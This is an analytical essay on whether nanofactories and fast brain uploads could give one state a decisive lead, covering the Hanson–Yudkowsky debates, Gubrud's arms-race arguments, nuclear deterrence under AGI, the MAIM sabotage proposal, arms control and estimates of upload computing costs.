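This is the strongest argument against a gradual arrival. If it is right, it's hard to imagine the world going decades with large nanofactories that can't reproduce their own structure. Even nanofactories that could do so might still need outside power, purified chemicals or control computers.

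It also supports the idea of a single winner less strongly than the idea of sudden change, because while designs are improving quickly, a better machine can matter more than an earlier one. In one of Phoenix's examples, a group has a design that will take two years to grow to full size. A rival who knows the design spends the first year improving it so that it needs only one year to grow, and the two finish at the same time.

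Phoenix expected someone to build a nanofactory before 2015, and thought it would certainly be possible by 2020. Both dates have passed, and no one has built even the first fabricator. The delay has come in the stage before the last three months, so it doesn't test his claim about them.

The same disagreement came up when the futurist Michael Anissimov predicted that the first nanofactories would lead to nearly exponential growth in nanofactories and their products. The nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall replied in *The first nanofactories*, a Foresight Institute post, that early machines would be temperamental and expensive. Skilled scientists would have to guide them through thousands of steps to build each new gadget, and a machine would be very unlikely to copy itself before it broke down. Some might be made of tungsten carbide and use carbon nanotubes as tools, but the nanotubes would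 have to come from outside. Owning one would be like owning ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1946. Hall expected many more generations of machines to follow, with the major governments getting through them fastest.

Futurismic's *How will the earliest nanofactories emerge?* quotes Anissimov's answer that a nanofactory is already huge and complicated, with more moving parts than a modern $100 million factory. Problems with the basic technology would therefore show up earlier, when people were working with single assemblers or small groups of them. Hall and Anissimov could both be right if they use "nanofactory" for different machines, since Hall's cranky gadgets sound a lot like Anissimov's earlier stage. But if the years of trouble come before anything worth calling a nanofactory exists, many laboratories will probably spend those years working on the same problems, and several may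 be close to solving them when the first one succeeds.

### Whether self-sufficiency pays

Hanson's deeper objection was economic. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argued that futurists keep imagining technologies and communities that need far less from the rest of the world than real ones do (autarky means self-sufficiency). Small tribes once made nearly everything they used. Over the last few centuries people have specialised, and factories now assemble goods from parts made in distant places. The gains from specialising far exceed the cost of transporting those parts, and they have made the modern world rich.

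New ideas spread in the same way. Each generation of smaller chips is harder to design than the last, but a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly. For a small group to outgrow everybody, its progress would have to depend only on its own advances, and those advances would have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

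Hanson accepted that self-sufficient factories were physically possible but questioned whether people would choose them. He argued that isolated groups become more capable over time, but connected groups do too and stay ahead. He had made the same point earlier on a mailing list, in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (Hanson, 1996), where he observed that anyone could already live as a mountain man, which isn't a bad life by historical standards but is a poor one compared with staying in society.

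Hanson's suggestion that people dream of autarky because human minds evolved in small tribes may be true, but it doesn't affect whether nanofactories would work. The economic argument is better, but it concerns what makes people richest, and a government preparing for war may accept worse products to avoid depending on its enemies. The efficient choice also doesn't always grow fastest. Suppose a self-sufficient factory takes two days to copy itself, while a version with imported chips takes one. If the chip makers need a year to double their output, the self-sufficient factories will soon outnumber the others.

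A self-sufficient group also needn't be small. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that all the factories in the United States can together make more factories. A century ago, Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in ore, coal and limestone and made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, though it needed a great many workers. Self-sufficiency on the scale of a country is fairly familiar, but nobody has achieved it in a system that doubles within days. Hanson's argument is strongest against a company or laboratory that tries to do everything itself, and weaker against a large state or an alliance.

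### Automation and local production

Hanson posted excerpts from the essay on 27 November 2008, the same day as Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that there are unusual reasons for molecular manufacturing to do without people. Automating one step gains little if people still do many of the others, because the line can't run at full speed and the firm still has to manage its workers. But anyone who wants to perform an operation a trillion times has to automate it, as chip makers do with transistors. At the molecular scale, parts also behave very regularly, and there are no people moving around the factory floor.

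Even so, he expected automation to increase gradually. Operators would look after larger and larger systems, as administrators of computer networks do, and some systems would eventually run without operators.

Hanson agreed about the gradual increase, but said that automation and local production were separate. Each group might automate a different part of the work and ship its output to the others. Production could then be fully automated and still depend on supply chains that cross every border, so no group could break away and keep growing on its own.

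Yudkowsky replied by pointing to computers. Special-purpose chips do many tasks much faster than general-purpose ones, and sending data costs almost nothing, yet an ordinary computer uses its own general-purpose chips instead of sending each hard task to distant special-purpose hardware. He admitted that this proved nothing. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing had each had time to adapt to their own circumstances, and that nobody knew which approach future changes would favor.

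A few days later, he wrote that many people in the 1970s had expected everyone to share a few huge computers, since computing was cheaper on big machines. They overlooked how much trouble it is to administer a shared machine, and personal computers became the norm. By 2008 computing was becoming less local again. He thought people had generalized too much from the personal computer and now expected everything to become small and personal.

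Larger factories can process bulk materials at a lower cost per unit because of geometry. Output grows roughly with the volume of the equipment and cost with its surface area, so cost rises as the two-thirds power of output. A plant with eight times the capacity costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Small plants, however, save on delivery and can offer more variety. Where patents give weak protection, a firm may also prefer to sell parts and keep its production methods secret. Often its own engineers don't fully understand how they achieve such quality.

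Hanson makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Automation doesn't imply local production, and the history of computing supports each side in different decades. But his argument doesn't show that local production would fail, and the factors he lists would change if machines could build more machines in a day.

### When making things is easy

A group with complete closure would still have to design things to build. Yudkowsky expected a gradual path mainly because he thought design would remain hard. Hall compared the owner of an advanced nanofactory to someone in 1946 who receives an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer with no software and has to enter programs in binary through a panel of switches.

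Phoenix was more optimistic. He wanted engineers to design standard blocks once and then specify a product as a pattern of blocks. He also thought that strong materials and cheap parts would allow simple designs that computers could partly work out. This approach seems plausible for a wastebasket or a washing machine. It would help much less with living things. Clemmensen (2003), *Social Implications of Nanotech*, warned that getting from computers and furniture to anything biological would take a huge amount of extra design work.

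Designers would also have to find the faults. Phoenix believed that bonds under low strain would almost never break, so any remaining malfunctions would come from mistakes in the automation, which engineers could correct. Karl replied that contaminated feedstock, stray reactive molecules and broken fragments would still cause errors, and that a reliable system has to cope with errors after they happen. Engineers would have to run real machines to discover the problems nobody thought to simulate, and that takes time even if replacement machines cost nothing.

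A head start can matter less when design takes a long time. Suppose factories double daily but a useful weapon takes two years to design and test. Both the leader and a rival one week behind will run out of room, power or materials long before either has a weapon to build. When the designs are ready, the leader is still only a week ahead, unless it has used its early factories to seize resources or speed up its research.

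Two days after the autarky exchange, in comments under another of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky distinguished between smooth, steep and cliff-like technologies. With a smooth technology, nobody pulls far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. With a steep one, a group can win through compound growth if the participants keep their results secret, but not if they share them. With a cliff-like one, a single further discovery can let a group take over even after everyone has shared their results. He considered AI cliff-like and thought nanotechnology was probably steep. If so, nanotechnology's gradual arrival would keep the race close only while the competitors kept sharing results.

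## From nanotech factories to armies

A state whose factories doubled in number every day could have millions of them within a month and still be unable to make weapons, because it would have to design the weapons first. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky allowed one exception, which was that the state could start at once if other people had already published complete, debugged designs for weapons that such factories could build. He also expected existing nuclear missiles to deter a state whose nanotechnology was still crude.

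In a comment on the essay, one reader asked whether Panama could have conquered the world in 1945 if it had been the only country with atomic bombs. Another answered that nobody would have attacked Panama, but that it probably had too few people and too few ways of delivering the bombs to take over the world. The same reader thought self-replicating machines would be different, because they can deliver themselves and don't need occupation troops. That may be true of machines that only destroy, but a government that wants taxes and working farms from the countries it defeats needs machines that can distinguish rebels from farmers, which are much harder to design.

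### Gubrud's arms race

Gubrud, whose 1997 paper brought armed rivals into the scenario, doubted that any nation would gain a decisive lead, partly because laboratories in many countries were already working on the steps toward molecular manufacturing. He also thought that finishing early would be very expensive, so the United States might spend a fortune to gain a few years while poorer countries followed for much less. The leader would have those few years to decide whether to stop any competitor from arising. Gubrud doubted that politicians would dare attack a large nuclear arsenal. He thought politicians in a democracy would probably reject even an unprovoked war against a large country without nuclear weapons.

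Gubrud expected several powers to get the technology at about the same time, and he worried mainly about what they would do next. Cold War strategists called an arms race unstable if a state could gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis unstable if it could gain one by moving first. He thought a confrontation between powers with self-replicating factories would be unstable in both ways.

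The arms race would be unstable because arsenals would be so easy to enlarge. The Cold War arms race was slowed by the people running it, who got tired, made mistakes and went home at night. Automated factories would remove that limit, and Gubrud doubted that any country would keep a small army for long when it could have a vastly larger one at little cost. Once one country started to build, its rivals would have to build too or fall behind. In his typical case, replicators copy themselves about every 15 minutes until they run short of matter or energy, then make larger production machines, which make the weapons. The whole build-up could take as little as a day. If two countries started with equal numbers of replicators, one that spent an hour deciding how to respond would miss four generations and face sixteen times as many as it had.

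Fifteen minutes is close to Drexler's first estimate and is open to the same doubts. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need vats, special feedstocks and more energy. But his argument holds for any doubling time much shorter than the time a rival needs to notice and respond.

Trade might not restrain these countries either. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that countries able to make everything they need have less reason to stay on good terms with one another. It predicts an arms race that is unlikely to settle into a stable balance like that of the Cold War. This prediction assumes nearly complete self-sufficiency, so Hanson's doubts about autarky count against it.

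Gubrud thought the worst case was nanotechnology arriving with or after advanced AI. Automated engineers could then design weapons as soon as the factories existed, without the delay that reassured Yudkowsky. If nanotechnology came earlier, people would have more time to get used to self-copying factories. Yudkowsky wanted uploads to come before nanotechnology so that the first ones would run on slow computers, but that order would leave the danger Gubrud described.

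### Two weeks late

Suppose two equal powers each start with 1,000 armed drones and double the number every week, but one starts two weeks after the other. When the late power has its first 1,000, the leader has 4,000. As long as both keep doubling at this rate, the leader has four times as many drones.

Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914, estimates how much numbers matter in battle. Suppose side A has A drones, each of which destroys *a* enemy drones per day, and side B has B drones, each of which destroys *b*. Side B then loses *a*A drones per day and side A loses *b*B. As both numbers fall, *a*A² − *b*B² stays constant, so a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each drone times the square of the number of drones.

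If both sides' drones are equally good, the leader's 4-to-1 advantage in numbers gives it sixteen times the fighting strength. The advantage is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also has more drones for the enemy to destroy. If the two sides fight to the end, the leader destroys all 1,000 enemy drones and keeps √(4,000² − 1,000²), or about 3,873, of its own 4,000, a loss of about 127.

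The law assumes that every drone can fire at every enemy drone and switches targets as soon as it destroys one, and that neither side gets reinforcements. If the drones could only fight one against one, the leader would lose 1,000 and keep 3,000. If the late power hid its drones well, the leader would waste much of its fire. The late power could also cancel the leader's advantage with better drones, but each would have to be sixteen times as effective as one of the leader's.

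The example also leaves out the forces that both powers already have. If each has an old army worth 100,000 drones, the leader's two-week lead gives it the equivalent of 104,000 drones against 101,000, which is hardly an advantage. Seven weeks later it has 612,000 against 228,000, or about 2.7 to 1. The late power therefore has some weeks to notice what is happening and might use them to attack.

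A surprise attack has much the same effect as a head start. If two powers have 1,000 drones each and one destroys half of the other's before they can respond, the attacker has four times the fighting strength and can destroy the rest while losing 134 of its own. Gubrud thought the temptation to strike first would be strongest in the oceans and in space, where no border separates the two forces. A drone firing at a kilometre per second hits a target one metre away in a thousandth of a second, while a radio warning from 3,000 kilometres away takes ten times as long to arrive. An attacker that fires everywhere at once can therefore destroy much of the other force before a warning reaches it. The advantage of striking first grows with the number of drones, because they sit closer together.

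A power with slower factories might therefore start building in secret and strike before its rival overtakes it. A superpower with a large old arsenal might attack a newcomer that is growing quickly. Gubrud expected such pressures even between equals, and he thought real rivals would never be exactly equal.

### What a surviving nuclear force changes

Lanchester's law predicts which side destroys the other's army. Destroying the army used to settle most wars, because an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army before it could ruin the country. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities while the defending army is still intact. The political scientist James Fearon takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling and applies it to advanced AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research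 organisation RAND.

In the example, the late power can't win the battle, but it can still destroy the leader's cities if some of its nuclear weapons survive. Suppose it has 100 warheads on separate launchers and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, the leader stops all 100 only about 37% of the time. To be 90% sure of stopping them all, it needs a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because one good decoy could save many warheads and one successful attack on the communications network could disable many.

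Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion with a small arsenal, and thousands of additional American warheads don't change that. Fearon concludes that enormous economic growth wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival either, which is a serious problem for a scenario in which a country's rise to dominance starts with factories.

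But nuclear weapons don't protect everything equally well. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A state will accept great risk to survive, but perhaps not to keep a stretch of seabed. He accepts that the first state to use a new military technology well might seize marginal territory. Gubrud expected the most serious disputes to concern resources that nanotechnology would make usable, in the oceans, in space and in places such as Antarctica. The leading state might take these without giving anyone a good enough reason to use nuclear weapons, and the resources could let its factories keep growing after its rivals' factories had stopped.

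### Whether a leader could disarm a nuclear power

Recent writers have examined whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could remove this protection. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubted it in their *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" They explained why in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They consider three methods a state could use: destroying all of its rival's weapons in one attack, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles.

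Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. Defenders could respond with jamming, or with loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. An attacker would also need to find every submarine at the same time, because a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads.

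The trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles are more vulnerable. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study, and AI could analyse them to greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bomb. But the defences are cheap and don't need advanced AI. A government can put netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive the real ones faster.

Missile defence has to distinguish real warheads from decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for their commanders to open if they judge that an attack has destroyed the country.

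Nobody could rehearse any of these attacks against the real target. Fearon adds that even a very intelligent machine couldn't calculate reliable odds for thousands of steps that no one has ever tried together. A leader who ordered the attack would be risking many cities by relying on a simulation.

These arguments are convincing for AI alone, but several of them depend on hardware being expensive. Winter-Levy thinks it would take an enormous number of underwater vehicles to make even part of the ocean transparent, but nanofactories would be well suited to making things in such numbers. Gubrud expected them to fill the seas with tiny sensors, until nothing as large as a missile submarine could hide within the sensors' reach. He also imagined insect-sized machines that sneak into an enemy's territory and disable its missiles, cheap interceptors in almost any number, and deep shelters for a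 whole population. He thought an advanced power with all of these could disarm even the United States of his day.

He added that this assumes one side does nothing in response. The United States could build nuclear weapons by the hundred thousand with conventional technology, and nanotechnology might raise that to millions. Radiation would probably damage small machines easily, so a defender could contaminate the ground they have to cross. Fearon passes on a suggestion that submarines could move to lakes inside their own countries, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where it would be easier to keep foreign sensors out. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could also hide bombs in its enemy's cities in advance. Gubrud nevertheless concluded that nanotechnology would make deterrence obsolete. His own list of countermeasures better supports the weaker claim that deterrence would become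 more frightening and less reliable.

Other writers are more worried. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could weaken mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Lieutenant General John Shanahan warns that AI that can reliably locate submarines could make a state less confident that it can retaliate. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts such fears with RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may help the side that is hiding by making deception more effective.

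Part of the disagreement is about how much of an enemy's arsenal an attacker needs to destroy. Many academics think an attack that destroys 90% of it is still useless, because the other 10% would devastate the attacker. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes a threat more believable. If the leading power accepts the second view, imperfect weapons might be enough to tempt it.

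The size of the lead matters even more. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that dangerous periods could open if AI improved faster than other states could adapt. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters. That advantage was never large enough for a disarming attack. A rival could see millions of new sensors going into the sea but might not notice that an intelligence agency had become much better at reading the data it already had.

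A lead of a week or two would therefore probably not be enough to disarm a major nuclear power. The leader would have to design the system, spread it across the oceans and over its rival's territory, and come to trust it, while the rival would only have to make the result uncertain. A lead of several years, with factories that could turn a design into millions of machines within days, would be much more dangerous. Fearon's argument relies partly on how long it takes to turn an idea into a working weapon, and nanofactories would shorten the manufacturing part of that process.

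### Attacking the leader before it is ready

Rivals who fear that a leader will eventually disarm them have a reason to act early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let another gain a "strategic monopoly", an advantage that overturns the nuclear balance and lets one state impose its will on all the others. A state that tried to gain one through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

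The sabotage would begin quietly, with spies reading the developers' messages and hackers spoiling the AI's training so that it performed badly. If this failed, a state could openly attack the computers or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The leader couldn't easily protect itself. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. Such plans have some precedent, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

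If Fearon is right that nuclear powers can still retaliate after a rival gets AGI, the rival's lead doesn't threaten their survival, and they have much less reason to risk a war by making these attacks. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, answers that governments act on what they believe, so a false report that a rival will soon be able to disarm everyone could cause an attack as easily as a true one. He also notes that China might prefer to let American companies lead and then copy their results, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Threats of punishment are also weak against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

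The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concludes that if deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and if it doesn't, the threatened states will take great risks to restore it and everyone will be in danger regardless of who wins. This is a good argument against racing for domination, though a government may still race because it fears coming second.

MAIM would work less well against nanofactories than against data centres. A data centre is a huge building that satellites can photograph, and it depends on chips that take years to replace in large numbers. A nanofactory might fit on a desk. If saboteurs destroyed 99.9% of a country's nanofactories, the rest could copy themselves back to the original number in ten doublings, or ten days at one doubling per day. So the saboteurs would have to strike before the first machine worked, when they would be least sure which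 laboratory was closest and how close it was. Yudkowsky's uploads would be an equally poor target if a cubic metre of nanocomputers could run them.

### Arms control before the arms exist

In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), the physicist Jürgen Altmann argued for preventive arms control, which means studying a military technology before armies deploy it and agreeing to ban or restrict it if it would threaten peace, international law or human life. He applied this mostly to technologies nearer than nanofactories, such as very small armed robots. Governments can accept limits more easily before they or their rivals have the weapons. Gubrud makes the same point about timing but also notes a political problem. The people who campaign for arms control are mostly those who fear a war, and there are fewest of them in peacetime, when governments could agree on the most.

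Gubrud thought a complete ban on nanotechnology in weapons was easy to dismiss as unverifiable. A promise not to build huge arsenals is easier to check, because the danger comes from the sheer mass of weapons. Countries would have to allow their treaty partners' monitoring equipment on their territory.

If a government can accept a rival twice as strong as itself but no stronger, its monitoring has to be fast enough for it to discover cheating and respond within one doubling time. That is about a year for early robot factories, a week in the drone example and 15 minutes for Gubrud's replicators. With weekly doubling and inspections every four weeks, a rival that cheats could become sixteen times as strong between inspections.

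A fast build-up would be easier to detect from its power use than a slow one. At the 100 megajoules per kilogram that Freitas assumed, making 1,000 tonnes of weapons in a day takes about 1.2 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and releases a lot of heat. Spreading the same production over a year takes only about three megawatts, which any industrial country could hide.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish weapons factories from ordinary ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that nuclear technology is relatively easy to control because it needs visible facilities and has few civilian uses. AI's military and civilian uses look almost the same, so inspectors who looked closely enough to detect cheating would also learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel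 that makes military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. A general-purpose nanofactory would be even harder to control, because it could switch from making chairs to making missiles when someone loaded a different design.

In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests tracking the world's advanced chips, so that only a small amount of computing power has an unknown use. This might work because few companies make such chips, and their plants are expensive and hard to hide. If nanotech factories still needed one chip from an outside supplier, inspectors could count those chips. A treaty could allow factories to make 99% of their own parts but forbid them from making the last 1%. This would sacrifice some efficiency to keep every country dependent on a supplier that others can watch.

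Any such treaty might collapse in a serious crisis, when each side would suspect the other of restarting its factories. Gubrud therefore thought monitoring was only a beginning and the world would ultimately need "a single global regime" for security, with nations keeping their local laws. If this regime could reliably prevent its members from rearming, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, formed by agreement instead of conquest.

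## How fast a mind could think

A treaty on weapons factories would do little about the second stage of Yudkowsky's story, where the danger comes from minds that think much faster than people. The first uploads in the story run at 10,000 times human speed and reach a million times human speed within about two hours. The table shows how much subjective time passes for an upload at different speeds.

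| Speed-up | In one minute | In one hour | In one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 hours | 4.2 days | 3.3 months |
| 10,000 | 6.9 days | 1.1 years | 27 years |
| 100,000 | 69 days | 11 years | 270 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 114 years | 2,700 years |

If an upload running at a million times human speed asked a person a question and the person took five seconds to answer, the upload would experience a wait of 58 days.

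A human mind may not be able to use all the time that the larger figures would give it. Hanson (1994) suggested in *If Uploads Come First* that an upload might go mad or slowly lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. If the limit were 500 years, an upload would reach it in 18 days at 10,000 times human speed, and in about four and a half hours at a million times. Its owner could restart from an earlier copy, but that copy would have to relearn the work from notes.

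### Where "millions of times" comes from

The idea that a mind could run a million times faster comes from comparing the parts of brains and computers. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and light travels about three million times as fast. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about three billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as many.

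Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to copy brains neuron by neuron, argues in *Un experimento revolucionario*, an article in the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder, that digital minds could be much faster than ours because transistors work billions of times faster than neurons. That speed difference is roughly right for a single transistor. But a signal has to pass through many transistors in a row in each processor cycle, so the whole chip runs far more slowly than its individual transistors could.

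A mind running on fast hardware may still think no faster than a brain, because the brain's neurons all work at the same time, whereas a processor has to simulate many of them in turn. Suppose one processor handles 10,000 neurons and needs 1,000 cycles to update each one. One round of updates then takes ten million cycles, which cancels the processor's speed advantage, so the simulated neurons run no faster than real ones.

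The comparison with light is more useful, because the speed of light limits how large a fast computer can be. A signal in the fastest fibres needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light crosses a computer of the same width three million times as quickly, so an emulation on that computer could run at up to three million times human speed before its internal signals arrived late. The limit falls to about 450,000 times human speed in a computer one metre wide, and to about 1,500 times in a data centre 300 metres across. Most fibres in the brain are slower than 100 metres a second, so a clever layout could do somewhat better, but signals in wires and optical fibres travel more slowly than light in a vacuum.

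### What an upload would cost to run

An upload's speed-up is the available computing power divided by the computing power needed to run the upload at human speed. Engineers measure both in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations a computer performs each second.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much biological detail the model needs. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. At level 4, the model tracks when each neuron fires and the strength of its synapses, which are its connections to other neurons. Level 5 adds the electrical state of each small section of a neuron's branches, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside each section. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants thought an emulation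 would need a level between 4 and 6. Two expected a coarser model to be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of proteins.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed by multiplying the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second. For level 5, they assumed 10^15 stretches of neuron, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10^22 FLOP/s. They give 10^25 for level 6 and 10^18 for level 4, although the level 4 numbers in their table multiply to 10^19.

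Yudkowsky guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would provide enough computing power for uploads to outnumber a group of ordinary people. His guess can be checked against an example in Hanson's article, which uses Drexler's designs for mechanical nanocomputers. Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 instructions per second to run at human speed, and found that a very small nanocomputer could run it 260 times faster on about 16 watts. That is 1.6 × 10^16 instructions per second for each watt, or 1.6 × 10^22 for a megawatt.

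The next table divides this figure by each estimate of the computing power an upload needs. One instruction counts as one operation, and a single upload uses the whole megawatt.

| What the model includes | Operations per second at human speed | Speed on one megawatt of nanocomputers |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's assumption in 1994 | 10^15 | 16 million times human |
| Firing and synapses (level 4) | 10^18 | 16,000 times human |
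| Electrical state (level 5) | 10^22 | 1.6 times human |
| Chemistry (level 6) | 10^25 | One six-hundredth of human |

Yudkowsky's starting speed of 10,000 times human speed is therefore reasonable, at least for one upload, if level 4 is detailed enough. At that level, a team of 100 would need about 60 megawatts. At level 5, a single upload at that speed would use about six gigawatts, the output of six large nuclear reactors, and at level 6 it would use more electricity than the whole world does now. Fitting the computers into the cubic metre is not a problem, since at the density in Hanson's example, a megawatt's worth of nanocomputers would take up less than a teaspoon.

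Nobody has built one of these nanocomputers. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, performs 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If its memory and internal connections were fast enough, it would run a level 4 upload at two-fifths of human speed and a level 5 upload at 1/25,000 of human speed.

The workshop's disagreement therefore matters more than almost anything about the hardware, and it also means that an upload's speed could change suddenly. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to include more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out. They cite a simplified neuron model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces about as many of the firing patterns of real neurons as the standard Hodgkin-Huxley model, but needs only 13 operations per millisecond instead of 1,200. If researchers found that a level 5 upload could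 safely run at level 4, it would become 10,000 times faster on the same computer. A discovery of this kind is one way uploads could speed up tenfold in an hour, as Yudkowsky's do, though someone would have to check that the simpler version was still sane.

Brain emulation also assumes that a model can leave out everything below some level of detail and still reproduce what the larger parts do, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. The brain might have no such level, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if so, nobody will be able to emulate it.

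### Heat, distance and small bodies

Running an upload twice as fast takes at least twice as much power, all of which becomes heat. The sugar-cube-sized computer in Bostrom's 1998 argument matches a million brains. If each brain needs 10^15 instructions per second, that computer would give off about 60 kilowatts of heat at the efficiency in Hanson's example, as much as 30 electric kettles. Reversible computers waste less energy because they avoid erasing information. They could run much cooler, but they save the most energy when they run slowly, so a group that wants the fastest possible uploads would give up much of the energy saving.

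Physics would allow some improvement on Drexler's designs. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. Each instruction in Hanson's example uses about 20,000 times that, although one instruction may erase many bits.

Delays caused by distance are harder to reduce. A radio signal needs about a fifteenth of a second to travel 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the Earth. For an upload running at a million times human speed, this is more than 18 hours, and a reply takes as long again. At 10,000 times, the message takes 11 minutes. For two uploads at a million times human speed to talk without pauses that feel longer than a fifth of a second, they have to be within about 30 metres of each other, since the question and the answer both need time to travel. A government could therefore run its fastest uploads as a close team in one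 building, but not across several continents.

According to Hanson, the Earth would seem bigger to uploads in such a world, and space travel even slower. Interest rates would seem tiny, because a year's interest would take centuries of subjective time to arrive. Fast uploads would also find ordinary computers less useful. At a million times human speed, a three-gigahertz processor would complete only about 3,000 cycles per subjective second, while ENIAC, a computer from 1946, could do 5,000 additions per second.

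A human-sized body would be uselessly slow for a fast upload, so Hanson suggested smaller ones. If small muscles contract at the same speed in metres per second as large ones, a limb 260 times shorter completes its swing in 1/260 of the time. His upload at 260 times human speed would have a body about seven millimetres tall, with its 16-watt computer inside the skull. It would glow in air, or it could live under water to keep cool. Billions of these uploads could share one high-rise building, under an artificial sun that rose 260 times a day, if the building had enough power and cooling. A billion of them would need 16 gigawatts.

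This solution would not work at the speeds Yudkowsky describes. A body that kept up with a mind a million times faster than ours would be less than two thousandths of a millimetre tall, about the size of a bacterium, so the computer running the mind wouldn't fit inside. The upload would have to control machines from a distance or spend its time on work that needs no body.

Hanson also doubted that the first uploads would run very fast. Most of their colleagues would be ordinary people, and the physical processes they managed would suit human speeds, so the extra hardware needed to run faster might not pay for itself. Higher speeds would become worthwhile once whole communities of uploads shared them. This is a good argument about a labour market, but a state racing other states has a reason to pay for speed anyway, provided its uploads can do useful work mostly among themselves.

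### A mind that isn't a copy

An upload runs a program that evolved for neurons. Someone could emulate a pocket calculator by simulating the current in each of its transistors, but doing the sums directly would take far less computing power. An artificial mind designed for its hardware might have a similar advantage over an upload.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) estimates how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, without copying a particular person. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave a probability of less than 10% that more than 10^21 is needed. These estimates assume the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

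Much of the range comes from disagreement about neurons. A table in the full report, now on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists the computing power needed to simulate the firing of 100 billion neurons with different models. The simplest units in artificial neural networks need about 10^13 FLOP/s, Izhikevich's model 10^15, and the simplest version of the Hodgkin-Huxley model 10^17. Using a neural network to imitate a very detailed model of each neuron would take 10^21, and running the detailed models themselves might take 10^24. Several of the experts expected something simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley to be enough. Carlsmith warned that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates, and that simple models may look successful because researchers have so far studied the easy cases.

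Carlsmith used the brain's energy supply as a check. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Landauer's principle it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. He did not consider this argument conclusive, but he thought the computing needed to match the brain was unlikely to exceed the limit. Levels 5 and 6 in the roadmap both require more, so an upload at either level would probably use most of its computing power to simulate biological detail that doesn't contribute to thinking.

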